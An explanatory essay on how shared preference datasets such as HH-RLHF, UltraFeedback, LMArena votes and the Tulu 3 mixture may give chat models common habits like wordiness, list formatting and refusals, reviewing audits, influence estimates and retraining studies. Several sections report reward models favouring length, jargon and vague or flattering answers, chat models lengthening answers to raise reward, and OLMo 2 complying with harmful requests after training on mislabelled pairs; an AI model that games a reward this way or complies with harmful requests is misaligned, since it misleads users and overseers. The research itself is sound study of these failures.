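# How far shared preference datasets explain the common habits of language models

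## How can a preference dataset give a model a habit, and what would prove it?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label that marks the answer preferred by a judge, who may be a person or another AI system. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude use these datasets late in training, once a model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to steer it towards answers people like. Chat models from different developers share some habits. They write at length, use bulleted lists, and hedge and refuse in much the same ways. One explanation is that many of these models learned from the same few preference datasets and picked up accidental patterns in the data.

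### From one pair to a chat model

HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, includes a question about how long it takes to become a US citizen. One answer, two sentences long, lists five years of residence, an English test and other criteria, and puts the process at 8 to 12 months. The other opens with a disclaimer about lacking the statistics, runs to more than 300 words, and confuses applying for a green card with applying for citizenship. The annotator picked the long answer, so it is labelled "chosen" and the short one "rejected". Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reprint the pair in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* as an example of a bad label, because they judge the short answer more accurate.

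Suppose a developer trains on this pair anyway. One route goes through a reward model, which is a language model with an extra layer on top that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all the pairs, so the citizenship pair pushes the long answer's reward up and the short answer's reward down. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing. The two answers differ in length, tone, accuracy and the opening disclaimer, and the reward model can attribute the preference to any of these. Only the other pairs can determine which it should be. If the longer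 answer wins in most of them, length is probably the right choice.

In the next stage, the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to raise the scores. The scores stand in for the annotators' judgments, so if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the chat model learns to write longer answers, whether or not readers would want the extra text.

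Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes each pair as pushing the model's internal activity towards the pattern associated with the chosen answer and away from the pattern associated with the rejected one. This push includes every difference between the two answers, whether or not the developer wants the model to learn it, so DPO can teach unintended habits just as training with a reward model can.

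One odd preference pair has very little effect on a model. To produce a habit, the same accidental pattern has to recur throughout the dataset. Such a pattern is called an artifact, a regularity that predicts the label although nobody meant the label to measure it.

### Where an artifact can enter

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

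Pr(prompt) × Pr(answers | prompt) × Pr(label | answers, prompt)

To build a preference dataset, someone writes a prompt, one or more models answer it, and a judge picks the best answer. An artifact can enter at any of these steps, so a dataset can have a bad one even when its judges are careful.

The prompts in a preference dataset determine which situations the labels cover. For instance, Movva and colleagues found that annotators in the Community Alignment dataset tended to reject answers that mentioned environmental sustainability, apparently because the prompts had little to do with it. Those choices seem sensible, but a reward model that learns the association as a general rule will also give such answers lower scores when the question is about the environment.

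The source of the answers matters at least as much. PRISM, another dataset of human judgements, has answers from 21 different language models, which differ mostly in style, in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment instead used a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade them. The top answer became the chosen one, and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one. A trait of the stronger models in such a pool will therefore turn up more often among the chosen answers, even if it has no effect on the grades. For example, if the stronger models use more headings, headings will predict which answer was chosen.

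Preference labels reflect the quirks of the judges and the format in which they give their judgements. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of judgement on the same answers: a score from 1 to 7 for each answer alone, and a choice between two answers. The two formats gave conflicting results in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and 59.4% of about 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The conflict is less serious than these figures suggest, because they include cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and the disagreements clustered on answers of similar quality. Still, people tended to rate denser answers higher when scoring them singly and to favour accuracy when comparing two side by side, so the format alone can bias a dataset. That bias need not be towards length, since the study found no noticeable difference in length between the preferred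 and dispreferred answers in its comparisons.

There is also a limit on what can enter, and it follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Take some feature, say a closing offer of further help, and suppose for simplicity that the reward is the answer's quality q plus a bonus w whenever the feature is present. With f equal to 1 for an answer that has the closing offer and 0 for one that lacks it, the difference in reward is

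r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + w · (f(A) − f(B))

If both answers end with the offer, or neither does, the last term is zero and the probability doesn't depend on w, so the label carries no information about w. If this happens in every pair, the dataset contains no preference for or against the closing offer for a model to learn, however common the offer is. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences", and those that also predict the label its "expressed preferences". Bansal and colleagues discarded tied comparisons for a related reason, since the training objective cannot use a pair with no winner.

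Real reward models are not simple sums, so one may still score the closing offer highly even when the labels show no preference for it, either because the offer resembles something the data did reward or because the underlying language model already favored it. Supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which developers train a model to imitate example answers, can teach the habit directly, because a phrase that ends every example answer is the kind of pattern imitation learns best. So when a habit appears equally in the chosen and rejected answers of a dataset, the earlier training is a more likely source than the preference labels.

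### Three claims, and the evidence for them

People who blame a habit on a dataset tend to treat three claims as one. In order of increasing strength, the claims are that the dataset contains the pattern, that training on the dataset produces the habit, and that a particular released model got the habit from that dataset. Each can be true without the next. A dataset may favour long answers too weakly to matter, or a developer may correct for this preference during training. Even if a laboratory model does learn the habit from the data, a released model may have had it before any preference training.

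Researchers have five kinds of evidence to offer, and for a claim about real models they run roughly from weak to strong as follows.

#### Data audit

The easiest test is a data audit, which counts how often a feature appears in chosen and in rejected answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) audited 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection that pools several preference datasets and serves as training data for many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used technical jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time, a real but slight preference. For list-like structure, the figure was 65.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that scored answers on one of these features alone would match these rates by scoring answers with jargon about 0.18 higher than those without, and answers with lists about 0.64 higher.

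Audits are hard to interpret because features tend to occur together. An answer full of technical terms may also be longer, or come from a better model. Movva and colleagues partly address this with a regression. They estimate the win-rate change, meaning how many percentage points more or less often judges prefer an answer with the feature, while holding the difference in length constant. This controls only for length, and they say they cannot be sure their features cause the judges' choices. They also point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal, so an audit is still useful. It is good evidence that a model trained on the data will encounter the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the model will learn it.

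#### Counterfactual test

In a counterfactual test, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the rest as similar as possible, and see which version a model prefers. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add jargon to ordinary answers, so that a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can change an answer in other ways too, so to balance out these changes they rewrote the altered answer again without the jargon and compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

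The four reward models in the study, all trained on Skywork, disagreed with the human majority on jargon in more than half of the cases. Across all five features studied (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. So these reward models respond to surface features that people, on the whole, slightly dislike when they see them in isolation, which an audit could not have shown.

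This does not establish where the models' preference for jargon came from. It is much stronger than the 54.4% tilt in the data. Training may have enlarged the tilt, or the underlying language models may have supplied some of the preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge their pairs, and these too favoured vague answers far more than people did. Nobody outside the companies knows what preference data those models learned from. If models with no documented tie to Skywork err in the same direction, the error alone does not show that Skywork caused it. A preference for jargon in a model that scores answers also doesn't guarantee jargon in a model that writes them.

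#### Influence estimate

An influence estimate ties behaviour to individual training examples by calculation. The idea is to ask what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight, and to work out the answer without training again. For a pair d and a small test set (the "validation set") that captures the behaviour of interest, the influence is

influence(d) = −∇L(validation)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

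Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on the pair, meaning how that loss changes with the model's parameters, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the validation set. H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means that more weight on the pair would make the model do worse on the validation set. H has a row and a column for every parameter included in the calculation, so nobody can invert it for a large model, and every practical method is an approximation. Min and colleagues use one that also shrinks each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

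They tried it on HH-RLHF, first with a bias they had planted. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 pairs to favor the longer answer, trained a reward model based on Meta's Llama-3-8B, and ranked the pairs by their influence on a validation set in which the shorter answer was the chosen one. The ranking's score is the chance that it places a random flipped pair above a random unflipped one, so guessing would score 0.5. The influence ranking scored 0.80 for the length bias and 0.711 for planted flattery. Simpler statistical detectors scored about 0.6 at best.

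The next test used the original labels. Four annotators, two of whom had co-written the paper, reviewed the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the same validation set, without knowing which answer had been labelled as chosen. They judged 47 of these pairs mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random hundred. The citizenship pair is among the flagged hundred. This is fairly good evidence that the dataset contains a cluster of labels that favour longer answers over more accurate ones, and that the method can find it.

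But the result depends heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used one in which the chosen answers were the longer ones, the score fell to 0.202, well below chance, which means the ranking was nearly reversed. With short-answer pairs from a different dataset, the score was 0.620. An influence score always depends on which behaviour the researcher chose to look for.

They also flipped the labels of the pairs flagged as most harmful in the planted set and retrained. Accuracy on the validation pairs with a short chosen answer rose from 49.9% to as much as 64.1%, while accuracy on those with a long chosen answer fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. The flagged pairs therefore did affect how the reward model treats length, but it is less clear that correcting them made the model more accurate overall. The two groups make up the whole validation split, so overall agreement with the labels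 can be calculated from the published figures. It is about 49%, about what chance would give, both after the largest correction and for a model trained on the untouched data.

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives more reason for caution about influence estimates. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model misbehave on other topics too, with 6,000 harmless examples. The trained model misbehaved in 18.7% of its answers. Removing the 6,000 examples that a standard influence method ranked highest reduced this to 12.2%, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it to 13.9%. Using a language model to read and score the examples reduced it to zero. They also tested the supervised fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. Deleting the top-ranked tenth of those examples worked no better than random deletion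 for nearly every habit they tried, with refusal the clear exception. They used imitation data and a cut-down training run, so the results do not carry over directly to preference pairs, but they do suggest treating an influence estimate as a hypothesis to test by actual training.

#### Retraining experiment

A retraining experiment tests whether a dataset causes a habit by training the same model with and without a change to the dataset and comparing the results. Movva and colleagues did this with votes from LMArena, a website where users choose between the answers of two chatbots. They reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which users had tended to vote against a refusal, then trained a small reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%, and its other scores barely moved. Reversing the labels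 caused the improvement, since nothing else had changed.

Researchers can also hold the data fixed and vary the model. *Predictive data debugging*, from the AI research company Goodfire, describes DPO runs on Llama models of several sizes, mostly with Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models. The training improved the Llama models' general performance but weakened their resistance to certain harmful requests. When an unwelcome trait also appears in another developer's models after training on the same dataset, it is hard to attribute the trait to the original model.

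Removing many examples from a preference dataset changes a model somewhat whichever examples are removed, so the proper comparison is with removing the same number at random. When Rosser and Lee removed more and more examples that seemed to teach a habit of presenting both sides of every question, the habit declined, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that the chosen examples taught the habit.

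Even a clean result holds only for the model and training recipe tested. Because of cost, experiments usually use a small model and a single stage of training, and sometimes, as with LMArena, only a reward model. A released chat model has been through several more stages, any of which might create or erase the same habit.

#### Released-model tracing

Released-model tracing closes that gap by using the data a deployed model is known to have trained on. One step is to find the training stage at which the habit appeared. The online essay *where do llm values come from* reports measurements of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct after each stage, in which values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. Comparing stages narrows the search to one dataset, but it cannot identify which pairs in that dataset are responsible, or separate the effect of the pairs from that of the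 training method.

Xiao and Aranguri traced one behaviour of OLMo 2 to specific preference pairs and tested the link by retraining the model. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version almost never complied with harmful requests. After DPO, it complied about 7% of the time if the request came with an innocuous formatting instruction, but still refused the same request without one. They computed the direction in which the model's internal activity had shifted on such prompts and the corresponding direction for each of the 378,341 pairs in the real DPO dataset, then ranked the pairs by how closely the two lined up. They found pairs with reversed labels, where the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Deleting the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the dataset, and repeating the DPO training from the same starting point reduced the behaviour by 63%. Switching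 the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%.

A single chain of evidence supports all three claims for this behaviour, although more than a third of the behaviour remained after the deletion. The ranking may have missed some of the responsible pairs, or something besides mislabelled pairs may contribute. The same method also found two milder changes that came with DPO, bold section titles and wordier replies to "Hello". Xiao and Aranguri did not test these by retraining, because each test takes a complete DPO run and they preferred to study one behaviour thoroughly. The only evidence linking those two habits to particular pairs is therefore matching activity.

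They used OLMo because retraining requires the preference data, the training code and the intermediate versions of the model, and by their account OLMo is the only recent and competitive model family for which all of these are public. Outsiders can run counterfactual tests on a finished commercial model and audit any public datasets they suspect, but they cannot retrain the model without a dataset to see whether the habit disappears. For commercial models, the strongest of the three claims therefore remains an inference.

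## Which preference datasets are widely reused, and what do they reward?

Developers of open models and the researchers who study those models repeatedly use the same few public preference datasets. The table describes ten of these datasets or dataset series.

| Dataset | Date | Size | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Datasets in this table that it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 2022 | About 166,000 comparisons | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers | None |
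| Stanford Human Preferences | 2023 | About 385,000 comparisons in the first release | Reddit users | Reddit users, through upvotes | None |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 64,000 prompts with four answers each | A pool of language models | GPT-4 | None |
| HelpSteer series (Nvidia) | 2023–2025 | About 37,000 rated answers in the first release, about 40,000 comparisons in the third | Language models | Paid annotators | None |
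| LMArena votes | 2023–2025 | Releases of about 33,000, 100,000 and 140,000 conversations | Pairs of competing chatbots | Visitors to the website | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (Peking University) | 2023–2024 | About 167,000 comparisons | Language models | Human annotators working with an AI model | None |
| PRISM | 2024 | 8,011 conversations with 1,396 people | 21 language models | The people in the conversations | None |
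| Skywork | 2024 | About 80,000 pairs in the first release | Mostly language models | The judges of its source datasets | HelpSteer2 |
| Tulu 3 mixture (Allen Institute for AI) | 2024 | About 270,000 pairs in the version for the smallest model | A pool of language models, including the one in training | GPT-4o | UltraFeedback (prompts) |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | Almost 200,000 comparisons | One language model, prompted for four answers with diverse values | Annotators in five countries | None |

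Anthropic built HH-RLHF from two collections, and crowdworkers did a different task for each, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024). For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked a model for advice and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two, so the other was recorded as the chosen answer. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm, and their prompts ranged from questions about violent crime to one asking what you would write if you were eating alphabet soup.

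Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the chosen answers in the harmless part. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained the problem, as a developer would want. In 44.5%, the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or not understanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the rejected answer. A reward model trained on this part therefore often learns to prefer the less bad of two bad answers.

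The labels in the Reddit data come from users' upvotes rather than from annotators. Of the replies being compared, the one with more upvotes became the chosen answer. Nobody asked the voters which reply was more helpful, so the chosen answer can be a joke. Visitors to LMArena also ask their own questions and judge the answers by their own standards. For UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 mixture, a language model from OpenAI judges the responses, so the labels reflect people's preferences only indirectly.

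The datasets also differ in their prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares conversations in which users make claims of their own. Factual claims dominate in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment has relatively more claims about morals, relationships and how users see themselves. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues sorted the prompts of several datasets by task. Requests for information make up about half of HelpSteer and UltraFeedback and 38% of the Tulu 3 mixture. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning account for 2–6% each. A chat model's brainstorming habits may therefore come from judgements about quite different tasks.

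### Records of reuse

By 2024, other papers had cited HH-RLHF more than 1,000 times, and developers had used it to train more than 200 models, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. The second figure comes from Hugging Face, where developers share models and list the data used to train them. Neither figure measures how many people use the resulting models. Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 of the most influential papers that cite the dataset and found that most used it to compare training methods or mentioned it as background, so much of its popularity comes from research use.

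There is better evidence for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers list the comparisons they assembled for its reward models. About 1.4 million were Meta's own. Another 1.5 million came from seven public sources:

| Source | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums | 1,038,480 |
| OpenAI's summarisation data | 176,625 |
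| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 122,387 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 43,966 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 |
| OpenAI's WebGPT data | 13,333 |

HH-RLHF supplied less than 6% of the collection, but Meta didn't use the data in these proportions, so the totals don't show how much influence each source had. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount sampled from its safety data and the public datasets. It trained the safety model on all of its safety data and the whole harmless part of HH-RLHF, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10%.

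Meta's developers first used the public data to start training their reward models while their own annotators were still at work. They kept it because they saw no harm from it and thought it might make the reward harder for the chat model to exploit. The helpfulness reward model agreed with the labels on 72.0% of test pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, 80.0% of those from Stanford Human Preferences, and 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness pairs. Meta's pairs may be harder because they compare responses from two variants of Llama 2, but the model had clearly learned to predict the public labels. This shows that a widely used chat model was trained with a reward model that had learned from HH-RLHF, but not that any of the chat model's habits came from that dataset.

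The preference data for fully open models is better documented. For its small models, Hugging Face used UltraFeedback in SmolLM2 (2024) and included the Tulu 3 mixture in the preference data for SmolLM3 (2025). The Allen Institute has published the preference pairs themselves for its OLMo models. It made new datasets for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 instead of training directly on HH-RLHF or other older collections. The new datasets still aren't independent of earlier ones. GPT-4o graded the answers for both Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, so datasets can share a judge even when they have few pairs in common.

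Reuse is also easy to miss when a dataset has a new name. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new public datasets for the later stages of training rework older ones, by rewriting examples, merging them or collecting new answers from a stronger model. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) traces 83 popular datasets back to their sources and notes that some have only a vague description of those sources. Most of the data in these two studies is example answers for models to imitate, so the studies are weaker evidence about preference pairs. But preference datasets are also built from older ones. Skywork absorbed HelpSteer2, and Djuhera and colleagues made UltraMix by selecting pairs from five existing datasets.

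Developers who reuse a dataset also copy its mistakes, which are hard to count. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in their five datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the five, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and the Tulu 3 mixture, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs are probably mislabeled. In others, the two answers may be nearly tied, or the reward model may be wrong, since it too was trained on a mixture of preference datasets.

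Little is publicly known about the preference data used for commercial systems, because most developers of leading models don't publish their preference pairs. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this to licences and intellectual property. Outsiders sometimes know the goals of the training but not the data. For instance, Chehbouni and colleagues say Google's Gemini is among the models trained to be helpful and harmless, but two companies with that goal can use entirely different comparisons.

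The public record also doesn't show which firms developers hire to collect annotations. Meta's developers found that changing the vendor or annotation platform could markedly affect a model's performance, at least for the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. If two companies hire the same vendor, they may get the same annotators working to similar instructions, which could give their models similar habits even if they share no dataset.

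### Finding out what the labels favour

A dataset's documentation describes what its judges were supposed to reward, which may differ from what they actually rewarded. In early audits, researchers checked for rewarded features they had thought of in advance, such as length. More recently, they have tried to discover these features from the data.

One of the first was *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). In constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, called a "constitution", and a language model uses them to judge answers. Findeis and colleagues worked backwards from the judgements to the principles. They showed a language model one pair of answers at a time, told it which answer had won, and asked for rules that might explain the choice. They grouped similar rules and kept one from each group, then tested how often each remaining rule picked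 the actual winner and kept the best.

The principles carry information about the labels. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a set of 648 human comparisons, so that the worse answer usually won. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 34% of the time without the principles and 61% of the time when given principles recovered from half of the data. They also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 comparisons, and found a preference for longer answers and numbered lists in more than one dataset. PRISM's judges often favoured neutral answers, whereas LMArena's tended to reject answers that put neutrality ahead of information.

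*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to explain 18,319 votes from LMArena. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different reasons, and 21 broad categories covered more than 89% of them. Clarity came up in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. These may not be the voters' actual reasons, since a language model can nearly always produce a plausible reason for a vote. Fifty human raters mostly found the explanations plausible, but they were also guessing why someone else had voted that way. GPT-4o could also be using "clarity" to describe answers with headings and bullet points, which would hide a preference for formatting that an audit should find.

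Movva and colleagues avoid this by finding the features before looking at the labels. They first convert each answer in a pair into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the answer's meaning and style. They then subtract one embedding from the other. The result describes how the two answers differ, but not in a form people can read.

They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. Because those four numbers have to represent 1,536, the network has to learn differences that recur across the dataset. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of some quality, negative if answer B does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that way.

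The features are only numbers at this stage, so Movva and colleagues used GPT-5 to describe them. For each feature, they gave it five pairs in which the feature was strongly active and asked how the answers differed. They then had a smaller model judge 300 other pairs using the description, and discarded the feature if these judgements didn't match its values. They kept an average of about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset.

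The labels come in only at the end. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. With a β of 0.39, for example, the odds of winning rise by about half for each standard deviation of the feature. Movva and colleagues convert these weights into win-rate changes, which are easier to read.

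They applied the method to HH-RLHF, LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a later release of the Reddit data. To see how much the features explain, they also trained an ordinary reward model on each of the first four datasets and on the Reddit data. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over random guessing. They did so with only four active features per pair, which suggests that much of what a reward model learns is simple enough to put into words.

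The figures behind the average range from 93% for LMArena to 30% for HH-RLHF. Most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF, the dataset with the longest record of reuse, is therefore still unexplained. This may be partly because the method uses only the answers. When Movva and colleagues let the embeddings reflect how prompt and answer interact, prediction improved more on HH-RLHF than on average. They also excluded questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, and all non-English prompts, so their results provide little evidence about habits in those areas.

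The features are only correlates of the judges' choices, but there is some evidence that the judges noticed them. Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pairs. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. People are not always right about their own reasons, but this difference is hard to explain if the features had nothing to do with their choices.

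Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each. Forty-three of their own 50 features predicted the labels, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method missed LMArena's preferences for formatted answers and for unsafe ones, but its broader principles did at least as well on PKU-SafeRLHF. The two methods seem to detect different features, so a feature missing from one list could still be in the data.

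### Where the datasets agree and where they conflict

Each dataset in the study had its own autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues couldn't compare features across datasets directly. They chose twelve features that apply to almost any conversation. A language model then read 10,000 random pairs of answers from each of the five main datasets and marked which answer had more of each feature, and they reran the regression.

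The datasets often conflict. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, which PRISM's judges penalise more than anything else on the list. Reddit users like answers that take a critical stance and emphasise harms, but Community Alignment's annotators don't. LMArena voters also punish refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer answers that deflect unethical requests.

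These conflicts may reflect differences in the topics discussed rather than in the judges. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and someone who enjoys a joke on Reddit may not want one in those conversations. Preferences also differ within a dataset. Findeis and colleagues compared PRISM participants from two regions of the world and found that one group seemed to prefer concise answers while the other often wanted more detail, although they had only 30 comparisons for the first group and 80 for the second.

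Conflicting preferences can cancel out when a developer trains on two datasets together. Suppose each dataset has the same number of pairs in which only one answer contains a joke, and the joking answer wins 60% of the time in one dataset and 40% in the other. It then wins half the time overall, so a reward model with a single weight for jokes would set it to zero. If answers with lists win 60% of the time in both datasets, they also win 60% of the time overall, and the weight for lists is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same as for either dataset alone.

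The proportions in which a developer mixes the datasets can also decide which preference survives. If three quarters of the joke pairs come from the dataset where jokes win, the joking answer wins 55% of the time overall, and the weight on joking is about 0.20. Real reward models also take the prompt as input, so they could learn to reward jokes in reply to a Reddit post and penalise them in a discussion of religion. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, since standard training methods have no explicit way to represent disagreement.

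So if models from many developers share a habit that some datasets reward and others penalize, preference data can explain it only if the developers used the same datasets, or at least mixtures that favor the same behavior overall.

Across the datasets, judges repeatedly favour direct answers that stay on topic, and they prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. The preference for direct answers is hardly an artifact, because judges were usually meant to reward them. The preference for formatting is more likely to be one, since headings and bullet points can make an answer look more helpful without improving its content.

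But finding the same preference in separate datasets weakens the idea that models have the same habits because they share datasets. Reddit users, website visitors and paid annotators made these judgements separately, about answers from different sources. If nearly all of them favour structured answers, a company that collects new judgements will probably find the same preference. Two chat models could then both overuse lists without sharing a single training pair. The habit would still come from preference data, but the models would share it because the people judging their answers had similar tastes.

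A preference is better evidence of a shared dataset when few datasets reward it. In HH-RLHF, a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" raises the win rate by 8 percentage points, while in PRISM, asking the user to clarify or elaborate lowers it by 5 points. The two features differ slightly, but a model that often closes with a question is more likely to have learned this from HH-RLHF than from PRISM, if it learned it from either.

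The same reasoning can rule out datasets as the source of a habit. Chat models have often reminded users that they are AI systems. In PRISM, answers that avoid mentioning this gain 8 points, and in the Tulu 3 mixture, answers that talk about being an AI and its limitations lose 20 points. If a model trained on these two datasets still makes such remarks, the habit probably came from somewhere else.

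## Do preference datasets explain wordy answers?

Length is the easiest of these habits to measure, because a program can count the words in a dataset's answers and in a model's. By 2023, several research groups had noticed that chat models gave longer answers after training with a reward model, but most treated this as a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead asked how much this training improves anything besides length.

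### How much of the reward is length

"A Long Way to Go" used three datasets that were labelled in different ways. WebGPT has about 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, where upvotes determine which answer is preferred. RLCD has about 40,000 pairs, which no one judged. A language model wrote a good answer and a deliberately poor one to each prompt, and the good one was labelled as preferred. Meta also used data from WebGPT and StackExchange to train the reward models for Llama 2, a widely used chat model.

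For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model, then used it to train a chat model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All the models were versions of Llama-7B, a small model from 2023 far weaker than current ones. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
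|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, trained for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

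"A Long Way to Go" measures how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing the rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored almost the same before and after, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. Length mattered less on Stack, but the starting model already wrote answers close to the maximum length there, so it had little room to lengthen them.

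They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chat model only for approaching a target length L, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

A panel of OpenAI models, used in place of human judges, compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. Training for length alone did about as well as training with a real reward model (last two rows of the table).

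This would mean little if the panel simply picked the longer answer. To check, Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. So the panel was not just picking the longer answer, and training for length apparently improved something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect the improvement came from PPO's penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty discourages repetition, which may leave extra description as the easiest way to make an answer longer. Without the penalty, the length-trained model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

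### Tracing the bias to the labels

Singhal and colleagues changed one part of the process at a time to find the source of the extra length. They began with the reinforcement learning stage, where they tried a stronger drift penalty, left out very long answers, subtracted reward for length, and rescaled the reward. On WebGPT, the versions that trained successfully produced answers of 120 to 128 tokens instead of 230. But these answers were all longer than the starting model's, none of the versions reached the reward of ordinary PPO, and some attempts failed to raise the reward.

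Changing the preference data had a larger effect, at least on Stack. For each size of length difference, the researchers removed surplus pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This lowered the correlation between an answer's length and its reward from 0.55 to −0.09. Answers from a chat model trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and the panel preferred them to the ordinary version's answers 57% of the time.

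This retraining experiment is the study's best evidence that the labels cause the extra length. The study did not compare it with removing the same number of pairs at random, which for Stack would be at least 19% of the data, but random removal seems unlikely to have eliminated a correlation of that size. Balancing worked less well on the other datasets. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and PPO still lengthened the answers from 59 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted only 52.6% of the labels correctly, so it had learned almost nothing.

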